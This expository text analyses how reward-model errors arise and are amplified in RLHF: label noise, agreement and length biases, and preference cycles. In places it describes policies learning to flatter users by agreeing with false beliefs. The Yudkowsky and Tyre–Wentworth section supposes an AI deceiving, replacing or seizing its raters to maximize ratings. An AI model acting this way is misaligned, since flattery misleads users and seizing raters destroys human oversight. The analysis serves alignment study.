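| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |

With 25 similar pairs, flipping 20% or 30% of the labels barely affects the model, but it deteriorates quickly at higher rates, much as in the experiments. At k = 1, it memorizes every label, including the mistakes. Real reward models fall somewhere in between. Any mistakes that remain in the model are fixed, so optimization can select for them.

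Pan and colleagues argue that reward models memorize wrong labels and that policy training then amplifies the errors. Experiments give this some support. When Gao and colleagues trained on completely random labels, the policy won less than half of its comparisons with the original policy. It should have won about half if the random labels had cancelled out.

Wu found that random flips can produce an error tied to response length. In the DeBERTa models, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. A model trained on labels chosen by coin toss also tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Flips weaken a preference for length in the labels as much as any other preference, so the labels can't explain the increase. It more likely comes from the pretrained model, whose existing tendencies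 affect scores more when the labels carry less information.

Other evidence suggests that flips don't usually make reward models confidently wrong. Wu's models saw each label once, and confident mistakes on new pairs did not become more common as the flip rate rose. Training on the same labels repeatedly may be riskier. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained a Bradley–Terry model on its data eight times, with no added flips. The model's mistakes on RewardBench had an average reward gap of 3.8, equivalent to 98% confidence in the wrong answer. A model that already fits every training label can keep lowering its loss by widening all its gaps, so extra passes tend to increase confidence whether or not the labels are right.

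Accuracy understates how many individual rankings change, because pairs the model newly ranks correctly partly offset those it newly ranks incorrectly. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy was only 0.9 points lower than that of the model trained on the original labels, but the two models ranked 11% of test pairs differently. Retraining on the same labels would also have changed some rankings, so the flips didn't cause all of the difference.

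Wu then used the models for best-of-N sampling with up to 64 candidates on 200 prompts, taking the model trained on unflipped labels as the true reward. Improvement shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50% there was essentially none. These results measure departure from the unflipped-label model, not from human judgement. Every model's own score rose steadily with N, even when the model was trained on random labels, so a rising learned reward is not evidence that the labels contained any information.

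## Why consistent bias survives more data and grows under optimization

Random mistakes mostly cancel out once a dataset contains enough labels on similar pairs, but consistent bias doesn't, because it shifts the labels in the same direction. Adding more labels only makes the reward model learn the bias more precisely. Optimizing a policy against that reward model can then turn a bias that is barely visible in the labels into a large change in the policy's behaviour.

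### A preference of 55%

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good responses, one of which agrees with an opinion the user has expressed, and choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. If they gave no credit for agreement, each response would win half the time. The log-odds are log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, so the Bradley–Terry model gives agreement a bonus of about 0.2 points.

The table shows how well a developer could estimate that bonus from more and more of these comparisons.

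| Comparisons | Range containing 95% of estimates of the bonus | Chance of a majority against agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −0.19 to 0.59 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 to 0.24 | practically none |
| 100,000 | 0.19 to 0.21 | practically none |

A small dataset might miss the bias by luck, but a large one will reproduce it. Removing random mistakes doesn't eliminate the bias either. If random mistakes reversed 20% of these labels, the agreeing response would win only 53% of the time and its bonus would be 0.12. Removing the mistakes restores the full 0.2. It also restores the gaps that reflect real quality, so it is still worthwhile, but the bias stays about as large relative to those gaps.

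Suppose the base policy agrees with the user in 20% of its responses. KL-penalized training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × 0.2).

| Optimization strength (β) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses that agree | 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% | 93% |

With best-of-N, the effect of the bonus depends on how much the candidates' scores differ for other reasons. If the scores are otherwise equal, a bonus of any size makes best-of-10 return an agreeing response whenever at least one of the ten agrees, which happens 89% of the time. If other differences spread the scores with a standard deviation of 1, the bonus rarely decides the outcome, and even best-of-100 raises agreement only to about 29%. A small bias therefore has the most influence on a policy whose responses are already similar in quality.

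### Errors that a model can imitate

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared systematic and random errors in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which mainly studies whether a strong AI model trained on a weaker model's labels can become better than its teacher. In an appendix experiment, the teacher and student were both linear classifiers that answered science questions using numerical features from a language model. The teacher saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce anything the teacher did, including its mistakes.

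The teacher learned from 10,000 questions and labelled 13,000 more for the student. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher's labels more often than those labels were correct. A second student, trained on correct answers with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, became much more accurate than its labels. A third, trained on the teacher's labels with random flips added, recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy. Training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

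Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. In one set, all the wrong labels were on the longest prompts. Results varied widely between sets. The models learned the errors tied to prompt length much faster than the natural errors of a weaker language model. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

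Another test put the teacher's answer in the prompt, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" On average, students then closed 0.2% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers, compared with about 20% in the original tasks. The students had apparently learned to repeat the opinion in the prompt. This is an extreme form of agreement bias, since the stated opinion matched the training label every time.

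These experiments used models from 2023 and earlier and mostly yes-or-no tasks, so they are indirect evidence about today's reward models. More encouragingly, the strongest students copied the natural errors of weak models less than smaller students did. But Burns and colleagues warn that human errors could be easier to copy, because advanced models are likely to represent human behaviour well. In the 2026 experiments described above, Egashira and colleagues found a similar contrast under optimization. Their policies tolerated many random checker errors but exploited errors tied to a word.

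### When the learned reward favours agreement

In the 55% example, every agreeing response gets the same bonus. Real agreement ranges from gentle reassurance to endorsing a dangerous plan, and annotators may like the first and reject the second. Shapira and colleagues handle this by averaging over mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it:

B = average over mixed pairs of log(P(agreeing response chosen) / P(correcting response chosen))

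The average weights responses by how often the base policy produces them. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, B equals the average learned reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. The covariance identity given earlier then implies that weak optimization makes agreement more common if B is positive and less common if B is negative.

B can be negative even when annotators choose agreement most of the time, because a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, nine in ten agreeing responses might be polite reassurances that beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something outrageous and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses would then win 54% of mixed pairs overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the reassurances and −4.60 for the outrageous responses, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09,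 which means the learned reward is lower for agreement on average.

Even when B is negative, agreement can still rise at ordinary optimization strengths. In this example, very weak optimization reduces agreement, mainly by removing the outrageous responses. Beyond a β of about 0.1, the increase in polite reassurances more than offsets that reduction. Agreement rises from a base rate of 20% to 25% at β = 1 and 93% at β = 10.

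B can also have the wrong sign when no set of scores matches the annotators' choices. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which B is 0.32, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores average 0.07 lower for agreement. They proved that this can't happen if B is larger than E/[δ(1 − δ)], where E is the model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all choice rates and predictions lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.11 for an average error of 1 percentage point and 0.22 for an error of 2 points.

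Balancing a dataset between opposing opinions doesn't remove the bias towards agreeing with the user. Annotators may favour a response that supports a climate sceptic on one prompt and a response that supports a climate activist on the next. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement without learning to favour either side.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might reward agreement with a false belief. Annotators may find a supportive answer kinder, even when they know the belief is false, or they may share the belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, and using separate annotators should reduce it. They did not test this conjecture.

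### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took questions from public test sets and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user offered a mistaken guess ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged an earlier answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, an AI model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored all 128 responses.

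The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Writing equal numbers of each type lets the researchers measure the gap precisely even for prompts on which the base policy rarely agrees. But the instructions probably changed more than the level of agreement. Supportive answers may also sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts don't involve a false belief. One of the three example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

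By the same figures, corrections scored higher on most prompts. The average over the whole test set could therefore look good even though the reward model favoured agreement on a third of the questions. Optimization acts on each prompt separately, so it could still increase agreement on those questions.

Shapira and colleagues tested this by sorting the prompts into two groups, according to whether the reward model had scored agreement with the user higher or lower than the alternative. A different language model then wrote N new responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement became more common in the first group and less common in the second. After reinforcement learning, the language model also agreed with users more often than before.

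The best-of-N test shows that the gaps carry over to responses from another model, so they aren't just chance differences among the original 128. It doesn't show where the gaps came from, because the same reward model did both the sorting and the selecting. To link the gaps to annotators, Shapira and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

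In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on five reward models, four of them recent. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Agreed with a right suggestion | Agreed with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
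| DeBERTa (older) | 60% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |

The second column should be 100% and the third 0%. DeBERTa's errors seem to come partly from instability. When the user suggested the right answer, DeBERTa failed to rank it first 40% of the time, even though it had done so without the suggestion. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows a much clearer agreement bias, since it almost always follows a right suggestion and follows a wrong one more than half the time.

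A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 fits this pattern. It had made the model, then the default in ChatGPT, too flattering and agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's own explanation that such changes come from giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. But this is a company's explanation of its own product, and without a comparison in which only the preference signal changed, it can't establish how much of the behaviour came from biased feedback.

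### Length and confidence

Response length can keep growing, unlike agreement, which can't exceed 100% of responses. If annotators prefer a response with 100 words of padding to the unpadded version 55% of the time, each extra 100 words adds 0.2 points of reward. When the base policy's response lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 words, KL-penalized training adds 20 words to the average for each unit of β, or 200 words at β = 10. With a standard deviation of 200 words, it adds 800 words at the same β. Doubling the spread quadruples the growth because a wider distribution contains more long responses for training to favour.

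Some longer responses deserve higher scores, so a developer can't measure length bias by checking whether longer responses score higher. Fein and colleagues separated length from quality using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a deliberately wordy version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the wordy version.

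None of the five did. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was of normal length, but usually ranked it first when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to rank an incorrect solution above a correct one when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

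Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models with the reversed bias, still tended to score longer responses higher on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. So a reward model can penalize padding even when its scores rise with length overall. Someone following the usual advice to look for a positive correlation would have chosen the wrong correction.

Fein and colleagues also found a bias against expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When two answers were equally wrong, all five models favoured the one stated without doubt. A policy could easily exploit this bias, because dropping a phrase takes no extra knowledge.

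### Why the policy must be able to change the feature

A consistent bias affects the policy only when it depends on something that varies among the responses the policy could write to the same prompt. An annotator's general generosity or dislike of a topic cancels out, because only differences in score between responses to the same prompt matter. The policy also can't exploit a preference for whichever response is shown first if the developer randomizes the order.

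With the reward weights held fixed, the effect in Shapira and colleagues' formula is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the base policy's responses that show the behaviour. With a bonus of 0.2 and β = 10, a behaviour rises from 1% of responses to 7%, or from 50% to 88%. A model that gives the same answer whatever the user believes is therefore largely protected from agreement bias in the reward. This protection varies by prompt, since a model may keep its answers about arithmetic but readily change those about history to match the user's beliefs.

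An experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* could be mistaken for evidence that systematic errors are harmless. Besides the random labels described earlier, the paper tested what it calls systematic shift noise, which moved labels by one level on a seven-level scale from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better).

| Share of labels changed | Average RewardBench accuracy, labels moved one level | Average RewardBench accuracy, random labels |
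| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm. Each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors weren't systematic and gave the reward model no consistent direction to learn. They also never reversed a preference, since a label of +1 could become 0 or +2 but not −1. Random replacement reversed many preferences, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results. The experiment shows that a reward model can tolerate small random errors in preference strength.

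A uniform error might be harmless too. If annotators always exaggerated by one level, calling a slight preference a clear one, every preference would keep its direction. The model in this study learns where each level begins, so it could adjust for the exaggeration. But if every label moved one level towards the longer response, the reward model would learn a length bias. The study tested neither case, and it measured only accuracy on benchmarks, not how optimization affects a policy.

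### Yudkowsky's argument that the errors are "not random"

The best-known argument that biased ratings are dangerous comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons why advanced AI could kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns an inaccurate description of what people want.

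Yudkowsky stresses that this is a fact about the environment and doesn't depend on the learning method. The best explanation of how people rate things also predicts their mistakes, so a system that finds it will correctly expect high scores in the cases that lead people to make mistakes. He concludes that if such a system perfectly maximizes the ratings, it kills the people who give them.

Other items on the list connect mistaken ratings to that outcome. One is that a high rating can't prove an action was good, because deceiving, corrupting or replacing the raters also produces high ratings. Another is that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but not a goal that fits the training cases and diverges elsewhere.

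The first half of the argument agrees with the 55% example, in which a model reproduces the annotators' habit more exactly as it gets more data and fits the data better. But Burns and colleagues found that models don't always pick up errors that are hard for them to imitate. The second half is about AI systems capable of manipulating or replacing their raters. The experiments on agreement and length show that optimization amplifies bias, but they don't test whether it would lead to such extreme actions.

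### Small errors everywhere or large errors somewhere?

Eli Tyre questioned this argument in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue with AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Tyre accepted that ratings would contain systematic errors, but didn't see why they would be lethal. He reasoned that if a reward model is slightly wrong in a predictable direction, people should lose some value where it is wrong and keep the rest.

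Wentworth replied that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests that the ratings are nearly right. He thought a reward model that was slightly wrong everywhere would be fine. The danger, in his view, is that ratings are spectacularly wrong in some situations and optimization pushes toward those situations. He made an exception for outcomes that rank very low under both the ratings and people's real values, where large errors may not matter.

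Tyre offered a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and drifted towards light, easy books. He saw page count as an ordinary imperfect measure, with no wild errors. But the example can also support Wentworth's side, because page count may have been a fair measure for the books Tyre used to read and a poor one for the books he switched to.

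The mathematics of selection supports Wentworth on small errors. If a bias adds between 0 and 0.2 points to each response's score and the reward model is otherwise exact, best-of-N never picks a response more than 0.2 points worse than the best candidate, however large N is. This limit would hold even if agreement became almost universal among the chosen responses.

But a small lean in the labels can produce a large error in the reward. Suppose that agreeing with a user's false belief about a drug dose makes a response 3 points worse. If annotators overlook the danger and choose agreement 55% of the time, the learned reward treats agreement as 0.2 points better, an error of 3.2 points. The labels would look the same if agreement were harmless, so a developer needs outside evidence about the true reward, such as a pharmacist's judgement, to tell the two cases apart.

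Wentworth gave everyday examples of ratings that miss what people care about. After a day at a theme park, for instance, he remembers the rides well, although he spent 95% of the time in queues. A commenter on the dialogue suggested that most people, if asked, would put no limit on what society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, and that an AI system that took this literally would spend everything on one child.

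Another commenter, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, objected that even large errors need not ruin the outcome, because the result depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true value. A third participant replied that treating the rating as true value plus an error assumes that true value is part of the rating everywhere, when the rating and true value might be correlated in the training data and unrelated outside it. The first commenter conceded that the theorems' assumption of independence was a weakness, but defended the general approach.

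Tyre also wondered whether a trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations could solve the problem by teaching an AI system a concept of happiness with no important gaps. Wentworth thought a system could learn such a concept even without labels, but doubted that training would make the system pursue it. Whenever ratings didn't match happiness during training, pursuing ratings would earn more reward than pursuing happiness. After deployment, a system that pursued ratings might force the raters to press the approval button.

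Tyre objected that training would penalize anything like that. Wentworth answered that a system with an accurate model of its training would know the difference between simulated raters and real ones. The real people watching would give it a bad rating for seizing simulated raters, but if it seized the real raters, nobody would be left to object.

They still disagreed about how AI systems make decisions. Tyre suspected that training would instil simple aversions, such as an aversion to harming people, before a system understood the rating process, and that some of these would last. GPT-4 seemed to him more like a collection of overlapping habits than a planner with a single goal. Wentworth expected more general systems to rely mainly on planning, but conceded that this would depend on how they developed. In the end, Tyre thought the argument was a good guess about superintelligent AI, but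 he expected the reality to be strange in ways he hadn't predicted.

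## What a single score does with cyclic preferences

A reward model can represent a consistent bias exactly, because the bias only adds points to some responses, but it can't represent a cycle, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training still produces scores for the three responses. Depending on which pairs the annotators compared, those scores either hide the cycle or confidently rank the responses in an order that the missing comparisons would contradict.

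### How consistent annotators produce a cycle

In the bread example, three equal groups of annotators ranked the answers differently. One annotator from each group is enough to produce the cycle.

| Annotator's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Every row follows a ranking, but the majority preferences form a loop. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual preferences, call the loop a Condorcet cycle.

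Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that if no pair of responses is exactly tied, a reward that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. A reward agrees with a majority if it gives the response the majority prefers a higher score, by any amount. Without a cycle, the majorities put the responses in a single order, and any scores that follow that order agree with every majority.

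Checking every group of three options is enough to rule out cycles of any length. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If a majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If a majority prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

### How likely is a cycle?

Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They proved that with at least three annotators and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

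1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple case shows why the probability rises so fast. If three annotators each rank the responses at random, any three responses form a cycle with probability 12/216, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, and the chance that at least one of the ten is cyclic is 44%. With 300 responses it is 99.7%.

Random rankings are a strange model of preference, though, because if all rankings are equally likely, each response beats every other exactly half the time in the wider population. The population has no overall preference for a reward model to learn, so giving every response the same score would be correct. The cycles appear only because a sample of rankings differs from the population by chance.

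Liu and colleagues therefore proved the same kind of bound under a more realistic assumption, the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight λ. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to weight, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The probability that an annotator ranks response i above response j is then λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. So a single score describes the population perfectly, and the cycles come from taking the majority of a small panel.

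If A, B and C are one point apart, three annotators drawn from the Luce model produce a cycle only 1.1% of the time, and that chance falls towards zero with more annotators. The theorem covers this case because its constants depend on the number of annotators. The theorem also limits the weights to a fixed range, so scores get closer together as responses are added, and a fixed number of annotators will eventually have to compare three responses that are almost tied. A reward model that ranks those three wrongly loses very little.

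These theorems show only that a small panel's majority preferences will probably contain a cycle somewhere when there are many responses to compare. The whole population's preferences may not contain one, and a reward model trained on labels from many annotators may rank few pairs wrongly.

Liu and colleagues also simulated whole populations as random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixes gave a cycle. The simulation treats every mix as equally plausible, whereas real annotators agree about a lot. If more than half of them share a ranking, there can be no cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles also can't occur when people differ only in their ideal point along one dimension. For example, if every annotator has a favourite length and likes answers less the further they are from it, the majorities form a consistent order. A cycle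 in the population therefore requires annotators to disagree in more than one way, such as about both length and style.

### When annotators compare every pair equally often

Suppose a population's preferences form a cycle. Annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, and the dataset contains equal numbers of the three comparisons.

No scores can match these choice rates, so the Bradley–Terry model learns the closest fit. Pukdee and colleagues showed that this is the fit with the lowest KL divergence from the true rates, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. At that fit, the model predicts the same total number of wins for each response as it actually had. A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 30% of those with C, an average of 50%. B and C also average 50%, so all three get the same score.

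The model predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is 70–30. Its loss is 0.69 per comparison, and its accuracy on new labels is 50%. A model that could represent the cycle would reach a loss of 0.61 and an accuracy of 70%.

When all the responses have the same score, optimization doesn't favor any of them. KL-penalized training multiplies each response's probability by the same weight, which leaves the policy unchanged, and best-of-N has to break the tie at random. Since each response wins half of its comparisons on average, none is a better choice overall.

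This holds exactly only with unlimited data. With 100 labels per pair, chance typically leaves a gap of about 0.15 between two of the scores. At β = 10, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by 4.5, and best-of-N always picks the response with the highest score. A policy could then settle on one response even though the labels gave no reason to favour it.

A cycle may also leave the best response unaffected. In an example by Liu and colleagues, response D beats A, B and C with 53%, 52% and 51% of choices, respectively. Among the other three, A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time and C beats A 54% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate, as the Borda count does, which gives the order D, C, B, A. This order contradicts two of the majorities in the cycle, but strong optimization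 still selects D because it ranks first.

### When one comparison is missing

Now suppose annotators never compare C with A. The other two choice rates are still 70%, so the model puts A 0.85 points above B and B 0.85 points above C. Adding the gaps puts A 1.69 points above C, so the model predicts that annotators would choose A over C 84% of the time, when they would actually do so 30% of the time.

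The model perfectly fits both pairs it was trained on. If the test set comes from the same collection process, the model's accuracy is 70%, the highest any model could achieve on those labels. So the reward model trained on the incomplete dataset looks more accurate than one trained on the complete dataset, and the test results don't show the mistake.

Optimization then favors A over C because of the spurious gap between their scores. If the base policy produces the three responses equally often, KL-penalized training at β = 2 raises A's share to 82% and cuts C's to 3%, even though 70% of users would choose C over A.

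The developer's choice of which pairs to collect determines which option ranks first. A ranks first here only because annotators did not compare it with C. If they had skipped A and B instead, B would have ranked first, and if they had skipped B and C, C would have.

The pair doesn't have to be missing entirely. The table shows the effect of changing the number of comparisons between C and A, with 100 comparisons of each other pair and the choice rates held at their true values.

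| Comparisons of C with A | Learned gap, A over C | Predicted choices of A over C | A's share of responses at β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.69 | 84% | 82% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 78% | 73% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 60% | 47% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 200 | −0.32 | 42% | 23% |

In the last row, the model ranks C first, B second and A third. It now contradicts the majority preferences for A over B and for B over C, because the additional comparisons between A and C gave A many losses and lowered its score below B's.

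Unequal comparisons can easily arise in practice, for example when a developer compares each new version of a chatbot only with the version before it. If users choose version 2 over version 1 in 70% of comparisons, and version 3 over version 2 equally often, a reward model trained on the results would score each version higher than the last. It would do so even if users would prefer version 1 to version 3, because the developer never compared those two.

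### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A developer who has all the comparisons can measure how much of the data a ranking explains. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, split pairwise data into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part. Their method, the Hodge decomposition, expresses each preference as a number, such as the log-odds, then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to those numbers. The remainder is the cyclic part.

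In the 70% cycle, A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, each with log-odds of 0.85. When every pair has equal weight, a response's score is proportional to the sum of its log-odds against the others. That sum is 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 for all three responses, so the rankable part is zero and the whole dataset is cyclic.

Most data would fall between a perfect ranking and a pure cycle. In the next table, A is chosen over B 70% of the time, as is B over C, and only the rate for A against C varies.

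| Choices of A over C | Score gap from A to B, and from B to C | Cyclic part on each pair | Cyclic share of the squared log-odds | Do the majorities form a cycle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84% | 0.85 | 0 | 0% | No |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 11% | No |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 92% | Yes |
| 30% | 0 | 0.85 | 100% | Yes |

When A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time, the data have a cyclic component, but every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. Singh and Davidov (2024) stress this difference between a cyclic component and actual intransitivity in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. When the score gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, as here, the majorities form a cycle only if the cyclic component on each pair is more than twice that gap.

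Random slips alone can create a cyclic part. If three responses are spaced 2 points apart and slips reverse 20% of the labels, the gaps shrink unevenly, which makes about 4% of the squared log-odds cyclic even with unlimited data. Xing found a cyclic share of 4.2% in Chatbot Arena votes, including sampling noise, so a share of that size could arise without any cyclic preferences. However, slips at a rate below 50% never reverse a majority, so with enough labels they can't produce a Condorcet cycle.

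A Bradley–Terry model also doesn't learn exactly the rankable part. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that with win-or-lose labels, even a complete and balanced set of comparisons doesn't guarantee that the model recovers it. The difference is trivial in the table's second row, where the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.58 and the Hodge gap is 0.56, but the two methods can produce different winners when some pairs are lopsided. Suppose annotators choose B over A 60% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, as the majorities do. The Hodge method, which averages log-odds, ranks A first, because the step from 90% to 99% is much larger on that scale than the step from 50% to 60%.

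Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They divide this part into the curl and the harmonic part. The curl is inconsistency within triangles of responses whose three pairs have all been compared. The harmonic part is inconsistency around longer loops that contain no such triangles. If the inconsistency is mostly curl, the ranking may be sound for responses far apart in it and unreliable for close neighbours. In their illustration, gourmets' combined preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first.

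The certificate covers only loops that annotators completed. If they compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, there is no loop, so the decomposition finds a perfect ranking and no cyclic part. Most preference datasets have no loops because each response appears in only one comparison. A developer can create loops by grouping the responses, for example by the chatbot that wrote them, but the result then describes the groups rather than the individual responses.

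### How often AI judges produce cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to compare answers from three chatbots to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a public test set. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three newer judges on long answers to "how" and "why" questions.

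| Judge | Share of triples with intransitive choices | Study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

Tossing a coin for every pair would make 25% of triples cyclic, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. Random errors could explain the other judges' rates. A judge that has a true ranking but errs independently on 5% of pairs would match GPT-4o's rate of cyclic triples, and one that errs on 19% would match Gemini-2.5's.

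GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were intransitive least often when the chatbots differed clearly in ability and most often when all three were similar. This pattern could come from errors on close pairs or from the judge switching between criteria when no answer is clearly better.

Position bias explains part of the inconsistency. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed at least one of its three verdicts when the answers swapped places. When a verdict reverses, averaging the two orders leaves a preference close to 50%, and small chance differences decide which answer comes out ahead. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were also more common on instructions where position mattered, but some occurred where it didn't. Showing each pair in both orders, instead of one order chosen at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced position bias but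 made cycles more common.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 chatbots tested, but milder inconsistencies remained. The GPT-4-Turbo chatbot tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. A single score would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo also beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

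Even without cycles, the choice of comparisons affected the rankings. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by their win rate against one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 chatbots as the opponent, only 20% kept the same rank throughout. They also compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. After adjusting for answer length, the resulting ranking had a 96.4% rank correlation with that of human voters on Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% for the fixed-opponent ranking.

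Published rates of intransitivity can differ enormously because researchers count different things. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses that are part of any preference loop, among many responses to the same question. If the judge's verdict on a pair changes with the order of the responses, the pair counts as a tie, which links the two responses in both directions. So if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but its verdict on A and C changes with their order, all three responses count as intransitive.

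More capable models seem to produce fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate across 20 models choosing between Quora questions. On a set of work tasks, after filtering left 13 models, the correlation was only −0.25 and statistically unclear. This suggests that weak models with strong position biases may account for part of the trend there.

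### Are the cycles noise?

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) argues that most observed cycles are noise, because removing them improved results in choosing responses, ranking models and instruction tuning. Yu and colleagues likewise removed about a fifth of a judge's training labels to eliminate cycles, and the judge's agreement with people rose by 0.6%. These gains can't settle whether the cycles were noise, because cycles are most common among close pairs, where labels are least reliable, so removing them also removes many ordinary errors. A test that scores models on how well they reproduce a ranking also would not give them credit for capturing a real cycle.

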